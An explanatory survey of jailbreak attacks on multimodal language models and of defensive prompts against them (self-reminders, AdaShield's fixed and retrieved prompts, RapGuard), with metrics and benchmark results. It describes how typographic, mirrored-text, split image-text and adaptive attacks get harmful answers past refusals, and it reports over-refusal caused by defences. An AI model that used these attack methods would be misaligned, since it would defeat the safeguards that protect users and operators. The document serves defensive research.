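# Rationale-aware defensive prompting for multimodal language models

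## Why multimodal models answer harmful requests, and what a defensive prompt is

A defensive prompt is safety text that an operator adds to a model's input so that the model declines harmful requests without retraining. The models discussed here are multimodal large language models, which take images as well as text and answer in text. A static defensive prompt has the same wording for every request. In rationale-aware defensive prompting, the model first writes a safety rationale, a short analysis of what could be harmful in the particular image and question, and the system uses this to build the defensive prompt for that request. *RapGuard* (Jiang, Tan and Yue, 2024) proposed the method under that name.

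Such defences exist because a model that refuses a harmful question in plain text will sometimes answer it when part of the question is presented as an image. A jailbreak is an input designed to get an answer the model should refuse to give, and images have given attackers many more ways to create one.

### How an image reaches the language model

Most multimodal models join three components. An image encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors (lists of numbers). A projector, often a very small network, maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes in the projected image vectors together with the user's text and writes the answer. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, put the general scheme in three steps:

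$$Z_i = E_i(X_i), \qquad Z_{\text{joint}} = f_{\text{fuse}}(Z_1,\dots,Z_n), \qquad Y = g(Z_{\text{joint}})$$

Here $X_i$ is one input (such as the image), $E_i$ is its encoder, $f_{\text{fuse}}$ is the step that combines the inputs, and $g$ is the part that produces the output $Y$.

Rather than train a multimodal model from scratch, developers usually take a finished language model, which has already had its safety training, and add an image encoder. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that appears often in this literature, combines the CLIP image encoder with Vicuna, a language model of 7 or 13 billion parameters. Its developers left the encoder unchanged and trained the projector and the language model. MiniGPT-4's developers, who also released an open model, trained only the projector.

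### Why safety training on text does not cover images

Safety training mostly teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests written in words, while the projector is trained to convey the content of pictures. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting visual embeddings as "only semantically but not safely aligned" with the language model's text. The model can recognize what a picture shows or read the words in it, but may not refuse content that it would refuse if typed. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the same diagnosis.

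The extra training on images may have damaged the safety habits of LLaVA's language model, but such damage cannot fully explain why multimodal models answer harmful requests, because MiniGPT-4 also answers them and its language model never changed. Gong and colleagues reported that their image-based attack got harmful answers to 82.5% of requests on average across six open models, three of them versions of MiniGPT-4. The MiniGPT-4 versions must have averaged at least 65%, even if the other three models answered every request.

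*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) shows the gap most clearly. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 5.25% of questions about illegal activity when they came as text alone, and to 79.38% when the key phrase was printed in an image. In a smaller pilot on the same topic, a harmful question next to an unrelated photograph succeeded only about 5% of the time, so the mere presence of a picture did not cause the increase. For the image version, however, the researchers also replaced the harmful phrase in the typed question with something like "this product", so some of the increase may come from the harmless wording rather than the image.

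There is also evidence from inside the models. *ShiftDC* is a technique that removes the change an image causes in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) reports that with this change removed, models classified image-and-text requests as safe or unsafe about as accurately as they classified text alone. This suggests that the model keeps its ability to recognise harmful requests, but the image causes it to misclassify them as safe.

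These are mostly old models, and the simplest attack has since become much less effective. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, tested FigStep-style images, which carry the request as printed text, on five later models. The success rate was 0% on GPT-4o, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 29% on Gemma-3-4B and 73% on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. When the text in the image was mirrored, the rate rose to 81% on GPT-4o but only 2% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some developers seem to have blocked a well-known format without fixing the underlying weakness, though the experiment does not establish why the models differ.

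Adding an image can also make a model refuse more often. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank white picture to unchanged requests, with no defence in place. The picture raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound risky from 12% to 63%. On harmful prompts, it raised the rate of harmful answers from the open model pixtral-12b from 48% to 81%. Tests of a defence therefore need a baseline from the same model with the images already attached. Otherwise, an effect of the image may be mistaken for an effect of the defence.

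### The kinds of harmful input

Five kinds of input come up in tests of these defences, and they differ in where the harm is located.

- A plainly harmful question. The user types "How can I read my flatmate's private messages without her noticing?" and attaches some picture or other. All of the harm is in the text.
- Harmful words drawn in an image. The picture is a white card bearing the words "fake parking permit", and the typed text asks how to make the item named on the card.
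- A picture related to the harmful topic. A photograph of a locked bicycle accompanies a question about how to ride off on it without the owner's key.
- Optimised pixel noise. The picture looks like an ordinary beach, but an attacker has used an algorithm to nudge its pixel values until the model becomes likely to comply with a request to insult someone.
- An image and a text that are harmless apart and harmful together. Jiang and colleagues give the case of a picture of a child and a separate text about wine. In their worked illustration, the picture shows alcoholic drinks and the text reads "Teach a kid to buy this drink", which would be a perfectly good request about apple juice.

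Structure-based attacks put readable words or recognisable objects into the image, while perturbation-based attacks add pixel noise. In the notation of Jain and colleagues, a perturbation-based attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image, keeps it small by requiring $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, and searches for the $\delta$ that makes harmful output most probable. With $p=\infty$, for instance, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. The search is easiest for an attacker who has the model's weights and can compute gradients. An attacker without the weights can query the model repeatedly, or optimise the noise on another model and hope that it also works on the target.

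A rationale-based defence can identify a printed phrase or a bottle of wine in its written analysis. It is much less clear what it could identify in a beach scene with invisible noise, and the two safety test sets that Jiang and colleagues used contain no such images. A rationale is most useful when the image and text are harmful only in combination, because a check that looks at each separately would pass both.

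### Where a defensive prompt stands, and what it is not

A defensive prompt can go in the system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before the user's message, or in the user's message itself, directly before the user's text. In 2023, Liu and colleagues put theirs in the user's message, using a single sentence that told the model to refuse the questions that followed if they were unsafe and to explain why. On a reduced version of their test set, it cut harmful answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B from 77.33% to 15.68%. Other models improved less, which the researchers attributed to their being worse at following instructions. Gong and colleagues tried a modified system prompt against their own attack and found it ineffective. These two results do not show which position is better, because the wording and the attacks also differed. Jiang and colleagues put their generated prompt before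 the user's text, as does AdaShield, an earlier method that uses fixed or stored prompts and is the usual point of comparison.

One alternative to a defensive prompt is to retrain the model, which changes its weights. VLGuard, for example, fine-tunes a model on a curated collection of safe and unsafe image-text requests. Retraining requires data, computing power and access to the weights. Another alternative is a filter, a second model that checks the request before the main model receives it, or the answer before the user does. Llama Guard classifies content as safe or unsafe, and MLLM-Protector also has another model rewrite harmful answers. A third alternative, used by methods such as *ShiftDC*, is to alter the activations while the model runs, which also requires access to the model's internals. A company that can reach a model only through a provider's interface can use only prompts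 and filters.

A filter can catch what the main model misses, but it requires running another model. A defensive prompt relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to fool. It is also only text in the same input as the attacker's text, and nothing in the architecture makes the model prioritize it. Some systems add a self-check, a further call in which the model judges whether its draft answer is harmful. This works like an output filter, but it has the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the draft.

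### Attack success, harmless rate and over-refusal

Suppose a test contains $N_h$ harmful requests, of which $H$ receive a harmful answer, and $N_b$ harmless requests, of which the model refuses $R_b$. Then

$$\text{attack success rate (ASR)} = \frac{H}{N_h}, \qquad \text{harmless rate} = 1 - \frac{H}{N_h}, \qquad \text{over-refusal} = \frac{R_b}{N_b}$$

The first two carry the same information as long as the same scorer decides what counts as harmful. That scorer is usually a judge model, a language model that classifies the answers, and its mistakes make the measured rates less accurate. Converting harmless rates back into ASR helps when comparing defences, because a small rise in the harmless rate can be a large relative drop in harmful answers. For example, when the harmless rate rises from 95% to 98%, harmful answers fall by more than half, from 5% to 2%.

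In a hypothetical test, a model receives 100 harmful and 50 harmless requests. Without a defensive prompt, it gives harmful answers to 40 of the harmful requests and refuses 2 of the harmless ones. The attack success rate (ASR) is 40%, the harmless rate (the share of harmful requests that don't get a harmful answer) is 60%, and the over-refusal rate is 4%. With the prompt, the model gives 10 harmful answers and refuses 9 harmless requests, so ASR falls to 10%, the harmless rate rises to 90%, and over-refusal rises to 18%.

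Whether that is a good trade depends on the traffic. Zhang and colleagues give the break-even point as

$$k^{*} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\Delta_{\text{benign}}}{\Delta_{\text{harmful}}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $\Delta_{\text{benign}}$ the rise in over-refusal and $\Delta_{\text{harmful}}$ the fall in ASR. If one request in a hundred is harmful, the example gives $99 \times 14/30 \approx 46$. The prompt pays for itself only if one harmful answer is at least 46 times as bad as one false refusal. For some harms that is an easy call, and for others it plainly isn't.

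A harmless answer is also not always a refusal. Liu and colleagues found that some models seemed safe because they misread the image or gave off-topic answers. IDEFICS, one of the twelve models they tested, stayed safe largely by producing irrelevant text. Liu and colleagues therefore reported a refusal rate alongside ASR, measuring the share of answers that begin by declining the request. In the example above, the harmless rate would be the same whether the 90 harmless answers were all refusals or were 60 refusals and 30 descriptions of the picture.

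### The test sets

FigStep is an attack, but people also use the name loosely for SafeBench, the question set that Gong and colleagues released with it. SafeBench has 500 harmful questions, 50 on each of ten topics, which GPT-4 generated and the researchers then reviewed by hand. A small version has 50 questions in total. Papers that report "FigStep" results may have used the attack with other questions. For example, Chen and colleagues applied it to 313 prompts from StrongREJECT, a text benchmark.

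Liu and colleagues built MM-SafetyBench, which has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios. Each question comes with three images, which makes 5,040 question-image pairs. Later papers label the image types as follows.

- SD: a picture of the key phrase that the image generator Stable Diffusion produced.
- OCR: the key phrase in black letters on a white background. (The abbreviation stands for optical character recognition, the reading skill that the model needs here.)
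- SD+OCR: the generated picture with the printed phrase underneath.

In all three, the typed question refers to the image instead of naming the harmful thing. Some types are much harder to defend against than others. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, average ASR was 41.0% with text only, 45.4% with SD, 71.5% with OCR and 72.1% with SD+OCR.

Those averages depend on which scenarios are included, so two papers' figures for "average ASR on MM-SafetyBench" may not be comparable. In the legal, financial and health scenarios, an answer counts as unsafe unless the model disclaims expertise and adds a warning. In the two political scenarios, any expression of opinion counts as unsafe. LLaVA-1.5-7B already failed 79% to 95% of the questions in these five scenarios with no image, so adding one could not raise the rate much. Many of those failures are also not what most people would call harmful. Jiang and colleagues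 accordingly left some scenarios out. They mention eight in their text, but their results table lists nine, including political lobbying. Over those nine, Liu and colleagues' figures give an average ASR of 19.5% for text alone and 59.6% for OCR images, compared with 41.0% and 71.5% over all thirteen.

VLSafe contains 1,110 image-text pairs in which the text states the harmful intent openly. It tests whether a model still refuses such requests when they come with an image. A good result is weak evidence that the model can handle harm hidden in the image.

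MM-Vet has 218 open-ended questions, none of them harmful, that test abilities such as recognition, reading text, spatial reasoning and arithmetic. GPT-4 judges the answers, and researchers use the scores to check that a defence has not damaged ordinary performance. Small score differences on it are weak evidence. With AdaShield added, LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 30.5 to 27.2 in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, whereas Jiang and colleagues saw their LLaVA-7B rise from 33.2 to 36.0 with the same defence. MM-Vet is also a weak test of over-refusal, because its questions are clearly harmless. In the blank-picture experiment of Zhang and colleagues, refusals of neutral instructions changed by at most 2 points on three of four commercial models, while refusals of harmless but risky-sounding prompts rose by 23 to 51 points on three of the four. A defence could likewise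 make a model refuse more of these risky-sounding prompts without lowering its MM-Vet score.

Newer test sets record more detail. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) labels how severe the harm is and how well hidden it is in each of the two inputs. OmniSafeBench-MM gives separate scores for an answer's harmfulness, fit to the request and level of detail. However, the published claims for rationale-aware prompting are based on tests with MM-SafetyBench, VLSafe and MM-Vet.

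### Two attackers

A result against a harmful input also depends on what the attacker knew. One attacker has no idea that a defensive prompt exists and sends inputs prepared without it in mind. The other designs or tunes the input with the defence in place, which makes it an adaptive attack. Let $J(x)=1$ if the defended model gives a harmful answer to input $x$, and 0 otherwise. For $N$ harmful goals, with $x_i$ the ready-made input for goal $i$ and $\mathcal{X}_i$ all the inputs the attacker could send in pursuit of it,

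$$\text{ASR}_{\text{unaware}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i), \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{adaptive}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}_i} J(x)$$

The adaptive rate is at least as high as the unaware rate because $x_i$ is in $\mathcal{X}_i$, but the size of the difference has to be measured by experiment. Even a test with a determined attacker gives only a lower bound on the adaptive rate, since no one can search all of $\mathcal{X}_i$.

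Knowing about the defence is different from having access to the model. Researchers call an attacker with the weights and gradients white-box and one who can only send requests and read the replies black-box. A black-box attacker can still be adaptive, by noticing a pattern in the refusals, guessing the instruction behind them, and rewriting the request. Scores on ready-made collections such as MM-SafetyBench and VLSafe measure how a defence performs against attackers who are unaware of it. That may be adequate for a product where casual misuse is the main concern. Chen and colleagues recommend testing defences against adaptive attackers before deploying anything that will attract deliberate attempts.

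## Writing a fixed prompt and matching stored prompts to requests

Researchers first tried defensive prompts on text-only models. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, put the user's message between two reminders telling ChatGPT to be responsible and not to produce harmful or misleading content. They named the method after the reminders people leave themselves to stick to a plan. Researchers still use it for comparison. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) applies the 2023 wording unchanged to diffusion language models, including the instruction to be "a responsible ChatGPT".

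Xie and colleagues combined 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website with 10 harmful instructions and tested the resulting 580 requests on four models. The reminders cut ASR from 67.21% to 19.34% on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 at the time), from 20.00% to 4.65% on GPT-4 and from 14.17% to 4.97% on Llama-2. On Vicuna, ASR fell only from 86.69% to 69.62%. ChatGPT's starting rate is high partly because the researchers kept only jailbreak prompts that worked on it more than 20% of the time. Xie and colleagues suggest that a reminder helps only if training has already given the model values to be reminded of, and Vicuna's developers had put little emphasis on that. If so, reminders may also do little for LLaVA-1.5, which is built on Vicuna.

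Reminders on both sides of the user's message worked better than one, and a single reminder worked better before the message than after it. The reminders had little effect on ordinary work. On twelve standard language tasks, ChatGPT's scores changed by less than 3 points on eleven and fell by 3.9 on the other, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Like MM-Vet, though, these tasks are a weak test of over-refusal.

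Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 revise the reminder repeatedly, using feedback from a separate set of 370 jailbreak requests. The resulting prompt, a single one for all requests, reduced ASR substantially. AdaShield later used a similar loop to write many prompts.

### The first prompt to check the image

To defend against FigStep, Gong and colleagues added two sentences to the system prompt. These instruct the model to first check the image for text, and not to help if that text includes harmful instructions, because the model is a harmless assistant.

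They used the 50-question version of SafeBench, made five attempts per question and judged the answers by hand. ASR fell from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 64% on CogVLM, another open model. On LLaVA-1.5 it stayed at 92%. When a model judged the answers, the rates were lower but the pattern was similar, with ASR falling from 72% to 64% on MiniGPT-4, from 64% to 48% on CogVLM and from 72% to 68% on LLaVA-1.5.

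Later tests of the same two sentences match the original result on LLaVA but not on CogVLM. *SafePTR* (2025) reports that the sentences reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's average ASR from 52.3% to 44.8%, while AdaShield reduced it to 12.3%. *AdaShield* (2024) reports that the sentences reduced FigStep's success rate on CogVLM from 85.19% to 19.54%. The scoring method does not explain the difference from the original result, since the rate also fell sharply, from 62.74% to 16.05%, when a judge model scored the responses. The number of attempts per question may have contributed.

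CogVLM's MM-Vet score also fell, from 50.0 to 27.4. The prompt therefore did little on one model and cut the other's score on ordinary questions by almost half. Wang and colleagues wanted a prompt that would block more attacks with less harm to performance on ordinary questions.

### The four parts of AdaShield's fixed prompt

AdaShield has two versions. AdaShield-S uses one static prompt that the researchers wrote by hand, and AdaShield-A chooses from many prompts that a second model wrote in advance. The static prompt has four parts:

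- **Inspect the image.** The model looks for words or objects in the picture that point to something harmful, illegal or dangerous, and does not act on them.
- **Reason in steps.** After inspecting the image, the model considers it together with the typed instruction and decides whether the content is acceptable.
- **Say exactly how to refuse.** If the content is unacceptable, the model must answer "I am sorry".
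- **Say what to do with harmless requests.** The prompt ends by asking the model to carry out the user's instruction "safely and correctly".

The final sentence begins with "Instead" and contains no condition such as "if the request is harmless", so a literal reading would have the model carry out the instruction it has just refused. A clearer version would be easy to write, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

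AdaShield is also inconsistent about where the prompt goes. The paper describes putting it before the user's text, but several of the tested variants refer to "the above instruction", which makes sense only if the prompt comes after. Xie and colleagues found that position affects the result, so anyone reproducing AdaShield should try both positions.

To test the first three parts, Wang and colleagues removed or changed pieces of the prompt and measured ASR on CogVLM and the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. They attacked both models with FigStep and with the MM-SafetyBench attack, which they call QR for its "query-relevant" images.

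| Prompt | CogVLM, QR | LLaVA, QR | CogVLM, FigStep | LLaVA, FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.62% | 75.75% | 85.19% | 70.47% |
| Full AdaShield-S prompt | 16.07% | 24.43% | 0.00% | 26.05% |
| Full prompt without the refusal wording | 74.67% | 64.61% | 80.77% | 62.09% |
| Simple check of the typed instruction | 51.99% | 39.55% | 15.98% | 53.57% |
| Simple check of the image | 46.83% | 39.28% | 11.63% | 41.85% |
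| First step only (inspect the image) | 41.58% | 23.56% | 24.42% | 0.23% |
| Second step only (image and text together) | 39.41% | 24.56% | 0.23% | 11.63% |

The refusal wording made by far the largest difference. Without it, ASR on CogVLM was 74.67%, not far below the undefended rate, even though the prompt still included instructions to inspect the image, reason about the request and refrain from harmful actions. Some of this gap may be an artefact of the scoring, because Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a listed phrase such as "I am sorry", which favours a prompt that tells the model to use that phrase.

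The evidence for inspecting the image is weaker. A simple check of the image beat a simple check of the typed instruction in all four comparisons, but for LLaVA on QR the difference was only 0.27 points.

Whether combining the two reasoning steps helps depends on the model. Averaged over the four columns, ASR was about 17% with the full prompt, 19% with the second step alone and 22% with the first. But on LLaVA, the first step alone beat the full prompt against both attacks. FigStep succeeded on 1 of the 430 test questions (0.23%) with the first step alone and on 112 (26.05%) with the full prompt. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two steps complement each other, which fits the results for CogVLM but not for LLaVA.

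The fourth part, a sentence on harmless requests, has a different purpose, and Wang and colleagues tested it with MM-Vet. Removing it lowered CogVLM's score from 45.9 to 14.3 and LLaVA's from 35.2 to 29.8. Without any defence, the scores were 50.0 and 36.8. The sentence clearly helped CogVLM, but they do not report ASR without it, so any loss of safety from including it is unknown.

These results also complicate Xie and colleagues' explanation for Vicuna. LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna as its language model, yet AdaShield-S reduced LLaVA-1.5's ASR on QR from 75.75% to 24.43%. A model with little safety training may still follow explicit instructions about what to look for and what to answer, even if a general reminder to be responsible does not help much.

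### MiniGPT-v2: no harmful answers and almost no useful ones

On MiniGPT-v2, a third open model, AdaShield-S cut ASR from 65.75% to 0% on QR and from 95.71% to 0% on FigStep. But ASR doesn't measure general ability, and the model's MM-Vet score fell from 14.8 to 1.4 out of 100. Its knowledge and arithmetic scores dropped to zero, and its spatial reasoning score fell from 20.7 to 2.7.

A program that replied "I am sorry" to every input would get similar results. MiniGPT-v2 most likely refused nearly all the MM-Vet questions, though Wang and colleagues do not report how often it did. FigStep's prompt had a similar effect, with an ASR of 0% on FigStep and an MM-Vet score of 0.9. The fourth part of AdaShield-S was meant to prevent such refusals, but it barely helped on MiniGPT-v2, where removing it lowered the MM-Vet score only from 1.4 to 0.5.

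Keyword scoring also greatly overstated the harm there was to prevent. A judge model rated only 3.33% of the undefended answers to FigStep as harmful, compared with 95.71% under keyword scoring. Most of the answers evidently contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful help. The prompt therefore reduced harmful answers to FigStep by about 3 percentage points, but it also cut the model's score on ordinary questions by about nine-tenths.

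MiniGPT-v2 was already weak on MM-Vet, so anyone who saw its defended score without the undefended one might have blamed the model rather than the prompt. Someone might also have deployed the prompt after seeing only the attack success rate.

### Building the pool of prompts

Wang and colleagues found that AdaShield-S still performed poorly in complicated areas such as legal, economic and health questions. They blamed its single general guideline and argued that different kinds of request need different safety rules. AdaShield-A prepares such rules in advance. Its training does not change the weights of any model. It produces a pool of prompts in five steps:

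1. The researchers collect a few harmful requests from each scenario and send them to the target model, the one they want to protect. If the target gives a harmful answer, the current defensive prompt has failed and the process goes to step 2. Otherwise the prompt goes straight to step 5.
2. A second language model, the defender, reads the failed prompt and the harmful answer. It then writes a revised prompt and a short reason for the change.
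3. The target model answers the same request with the revised prompt, and a keyword check decides whether the answer is a refusal.
4. If the answer is not a refusal, the defender gets the new prompt and answer and tries again.
5. The researchers test a successful prompt on a small validation set. They store it if it also works on other requests, have GPT-4 rephrase it, and store the rephrased versions that pass the same test.

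The defender was Vicuna-v1.5-13B. Its instructions, printed in Wang and colleagues' *Appendix For AdaShield*, name the scenario and give its safety rule. They also recommend a strategy very close to AdaShield-S: inspect the image, consider image and text together, then either answer "I am sorry" or carry out the instruction.

In one example, a general warning about illegal and unethical activity failed to stop the target model from answering a request about adult content. The defender attributed the failure to a lack of specific rules and wrote a new prompt that named adult content and told the target model to check the image for it. With the new prompt, the target model refused the request.

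In step 5, Wang and colleagues store a prompt if its ASR on the validation set is below a threshold α, which they set to 0.8. This standard is loose, since a prompt could let through three-quarters of the validation attacks and still qualify. They also report that raising α lowered ASR in the final test, and conclude that careful validation matters. Their stated rule does not support that conclusion, because a higher α admits worse prompts. Either they describe the threshold backwards, or a larger and less selective pool works better.

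The refinement loop can compensate for a bad starting prompt. On QR, the prompt without explicit refusal wording gave LLaVA an ASR of 64.61% when used alone, but the pool refined from it gave 17.68%. The pool refined from the full AdaShield-S prompt gave 15.22%. The improvement is unsurprising, because the defender's instructions call for a reply that begins with "I am sorry" whatever the starting prompt contains.

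All the requests in the loop and the validation set are harmful, so a prompt that made the target refuse everything would pass every step. *Rapid Response* (2024) describes a comparable scheme for text-only models that guards against this. In that scheme, a language model writes a short defensive suffix for a known jailbreak, and the system tries the suffix on both the jailbreak and a harmless prompt. If the suffix causes the harmless prompt to be refused, the language model has to revise the suffix. AdaShield-A has no such check and instead tries not to add its prompts to harmless requests at all.

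### Finding the stored prompt for a new request

AdaShield-A stores each prompt $P_i$ together with the harmful request $Q_i$ that produced it. When a new request $Q$ arrives, the system finds the most similar stored request and uses its prompt.

To measure similarity, it uses CLIP, a pair of encoders that turn text and images into vectors. Let $z^T$ and $z^I$ be the text and image vectors of the new request, and $z_i^T$ and $z_i^I$ those of stored request $i$. The system normalises the vectors, joins text and image into one long vector, and takes the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction:

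$$s_i = \cos\big([z^T; z^I],\,[z_i^T; z_i^I]\big), \qquad i^{*} = \arg\max_i s_i$$

$$\text{prompt for } Q = \begin{cases} P_{i^{*}} & \text{if } s_{i^{*}} > \beta \\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Wang and colleagues set the threshold β to 0.7. If each text and image vector has length 1 before the system joins them, the score is simply the average of the text similarity and the image similarity:

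$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos(z^T, z_i^T) + \cos(z^I, z_i^I)\big)$$

Suppose a user sends a picture with the words "fake parking permit" underneath and asks for the steps to make the product named at the bottom of the image. One stored request has the same typed question and a picture about forged train tickets. Its text similarity is 1.00 and its image similarity is 0.78, which gives a score of 0.89. Another stored request asks for guidance on a financial activity. Its similarities are 0.86 and 0.60, which give a score of 0.73. The first request has the highest score, and 0.89 is above the 0.7 threshold, so the system adds the prompt about forgery.

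Next, another user sends a photograph of a dog and asks what breed it is. The closest stored request has similarities of 0.52 and 0.44, which gives a score of 0.48, so the system treats the question as harmless and adds no defensive prompt. But if the first user had sent the same picture with a casual question whose text similarity was 0.58, the score would have been 0.68, and the system would have added no defensive prompt to that harmful request either.

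Retrieval is easier on the benchmarks than it would be in practice. Every FigStep request includes the same typed sentence, which asks the model to fill in a numbered list. If the pool contains any FigStep request, the text similarity for a new one is 1, and the total exceeds 0.7 when the image similarity exceeds 0.4. Two images of black lettering on a white background would probably be that similar whatever the words were. MM-SafetyBench also builds its typed questions from a few templates.

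Wang and colleagues found that raising the threshold β increased the MM-Vet score, because fewer harmless requests received a prompt, but also increased ASR. Any report of AdaShield-A results should therefore state β. Later papers describe the method differently. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes it as retrieving a prompt for each request, whereas *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) describes it as able to skip the prompt when similarity is low. A version that always adds a prompt would probably block more attacks and refuse more harmless requests.

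### How much the pool and the matching add

The original results for LLaVA-1.5-13B and CogVLM are below. The keyword columns count an answer as harmful if it contains none of the listed refusal phrases, and the judge columns use a GPT model's decision.

| Model and defence | QR, keyword ASR | QR, judge ASR | FigStep, keyword ASR | FigStep, judge ASR | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, none | 75.75% | 67.71% | 70.47% | 87.21% | 36.8 |
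| LLaVA, AdaShield-S | 24.43% | 20.61% | 26.05% | 35.58% | 35.2 |
| LLaVA, AdaShield-A | 15.22% | 15.43% | 10.47% | 22.33% | 36.3 |
| CogVLM, none | 83.62% | 71.80% | 85.19% | 62.74% | 50.0 |
| CogVLM, AdaShield-S | 16.07% | 9.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 45.9 |
| CogVLM, AdaShield-A | 1.37% | 1.43% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 51.0 |

Both versions blocked most attacks under either scoring method. The fixed prompt accounts for most of the reduction in successful attacks, and the pool stops many of those that remain. In a later comparison on MM-SafetyBench, *MMJ-Bench* (2024) found a smaller gap between the two versions, with ASR averaging 3.5% for AdaShield-S and 2.0% for AdaShield-A across six models.

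Wang and colleagues call the retrieval step indispensable. They tested it by replacing matching with a random choice from the same pool. On LLaVA, ASR on QR was 18.20% with random prompts and 15.22% with matched ones. The fixed prompt, AdaShield-S, had given 24.43%, so about two-thirds of the improvement over it came from having the pool and one-third from matching. Against FigStep, random choice gave 11.67% and matching 10.47%, a difference that could be due to chance with 430 test questions.

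Matching helped more on CogVLM, where ASR on QR was 16.07% with the fixed prompt, 4.56% with a randomly chosen prompt and 1.37% with a matched one. Random choice accounts for most of the total drop, but the further drop from matching is large in relative terms and, with 1,448 test questions, unlikely to be due to chance. On MiniGPT-v2, all three methods gave 0%, which would be expected if the model refuses whenever its input includes a prompt of this kind.

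So "indispensable" is too strong a word for the role of matching in blocking attacks. A builder could get most of the protection by writing several prompts with the refinement loop and picking one at random, or perhaps by using the best one for every request. Wang and colleagues do not report how the single best prompt compares, which would be the most useful comparison because one optimised prompt is much simpler to run than a pool.

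There is better evidence that the threshold is necessary. AdaShield-A's MM-Vet scores are close to those of the undefended models, and on MiniGPT-v2 it scored 13.9, compared with 1.4 for AdaShield-S. Wang and colleagues attribute this to retrieval filtering out harmless requests. The timings are consistent with that explanation. On harmless requests, LLaVA took 1.82 seconds with AdaShield-A, 1.76 seconds with no defence and 2.78 seconds with AdaShield-S.

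AdaShield-A's MM-Vet scores therefore mostly measure the model without a defensive prompt. They are good evidence that questions unlike anything in the pool get normal answers, but almost no evidence about how the model treats a harmless question that resembles a stored attack, such as a request to explain a chart of someone's pension savings.

### What the pool was built from

Wang and colleagues built the pool from the same benchmarks they used to test it. They took 156 MM-SafetyBench questions for training, 76 for validation and the remaining 1,448 for testing. The FigStep split was 50, 20 and 430. The test questions are new to the system but share scenarios, image style and typed templates with the training questions. An operator serving real users would not have such a sample of future attacks.

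The pool of stored prompts closely fits its source. One prompt includes an instruction to consult the safety rules of "scenario 11-Financial_Advice", MM-SafetyBench's label for a category. It also requires the model to refuse to make any financial suggestion, so a user with an ordinary question about money would get a refusal if the system retrieved this prompt.

Another stored prompt, on political lobbying, has its final condition backwards, so it directs the model to carry out the instruction if it violates the guidelines. LLaVA refused anyway. It seems to have ignored the faulty condition and followed the prompt's direction to start the answer with "I am sorry". This is only one example, but it is consistent with the earlier finding that the refusal wording matters most.

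Wang and colleagues tested the pool on unfamiliar topics by dividing MM-SafetyBench into seven "easy" scenarios, such as fraud and hate speech, and six "hard" ones, which cover professional advice, politics and privacy. On the hard scenarios, LLaVA's ASR was 27.38% with prompts from the easy ones, 18.92% with prompts from the hard ones and 16.82% with prompts from both. On the easy scenarios, prompts from the hard ones did slightly better than the easy scenarios' own prompts, with an ASR of 10.95% compared with 12.67%.

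The pool can thus work on new topics, depending on which topics it covers. But the new topics came in the same format, with similar images and the same style of typed question, so this experiment cannot show how the pool would perform against a new form of attack.

A pool is also partly specific to the model that helped create it. With a pool built for CogVLM, LLaVA had an ASR of 22.26% on QR and 25.43% on FigStep, barely better than the 24.43% and 26.05% it had with the fixed prompt and much worse than the 15.22% and 10.47% it had with its own pool. CogVLM did better with LLaVA's pool. Its ASR of 7.33% on QR was between its results with the fixed prompt and with its own pool. LLaVA lost nearly all of the pool's advantage, although Wang and colleagues describe the results as successful transfer between models. An operator who changes models should therefore expect to run the refinement loop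 again.

Wang and colleagues limit their claims to structure-based attacks and leave a defence that also covers perturbation-based attacks to future work.

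## Generating a safety rationale for each request

AdaShield's pool of prompts covers only requests that resemble the attacks used to build it. RapGuard has the model write a safety rationale for each request that looks dangerous, rather than using a pool.

### Two complaints about static prompts

Jiang and colleagues see two problems with static defensive prompts. First, one general guideline doesn't cover the risks of a particular subject. In their example, a user asks about medication and attaches a picture of prescription bottles. The model gives unsafe advice with a general safety prompt, but recommends seeing a healthcare professional when the prompt mentions the medical context. Second, a static prompt doesn't account for harm that exists only in the combination of image and text, such as a request to teach a kid to buy the alcoholic drink in the picture.

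Neither complaint fits AdaShield very well. AdaShield-A already picks its prompt by similarity to past attacks, and the AdaShield-S prompt tells the model to consider the image and text together. That instruction may not be enough, though. *SURE* (Gou, Dong et al., 2025) tested AdaShield-S on LLaVA-1.5-7B against HIMRD, an attack that splits a harmful request between the image and the text, and ASR fell only from 62.29% to 52.57%. On a sample of MM-SafetyBench, where the image carries the whole harmful phrase, the same prompt cut ASR from 51.55% to 1.13%. This difference is consistent with the second complaint, but the split may not be the only cause, because HIMRD also adds wording that pushes the model to comply.

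### From the draft to the second answer

Jiang and colleagues describe the rationale first and the self-check last, but the full system runs them in the opposite order. Let $F_\theta$ be the model, $x_i$ the image and $x_t$ the user's text. The model first writes a draft answer and then judges it:

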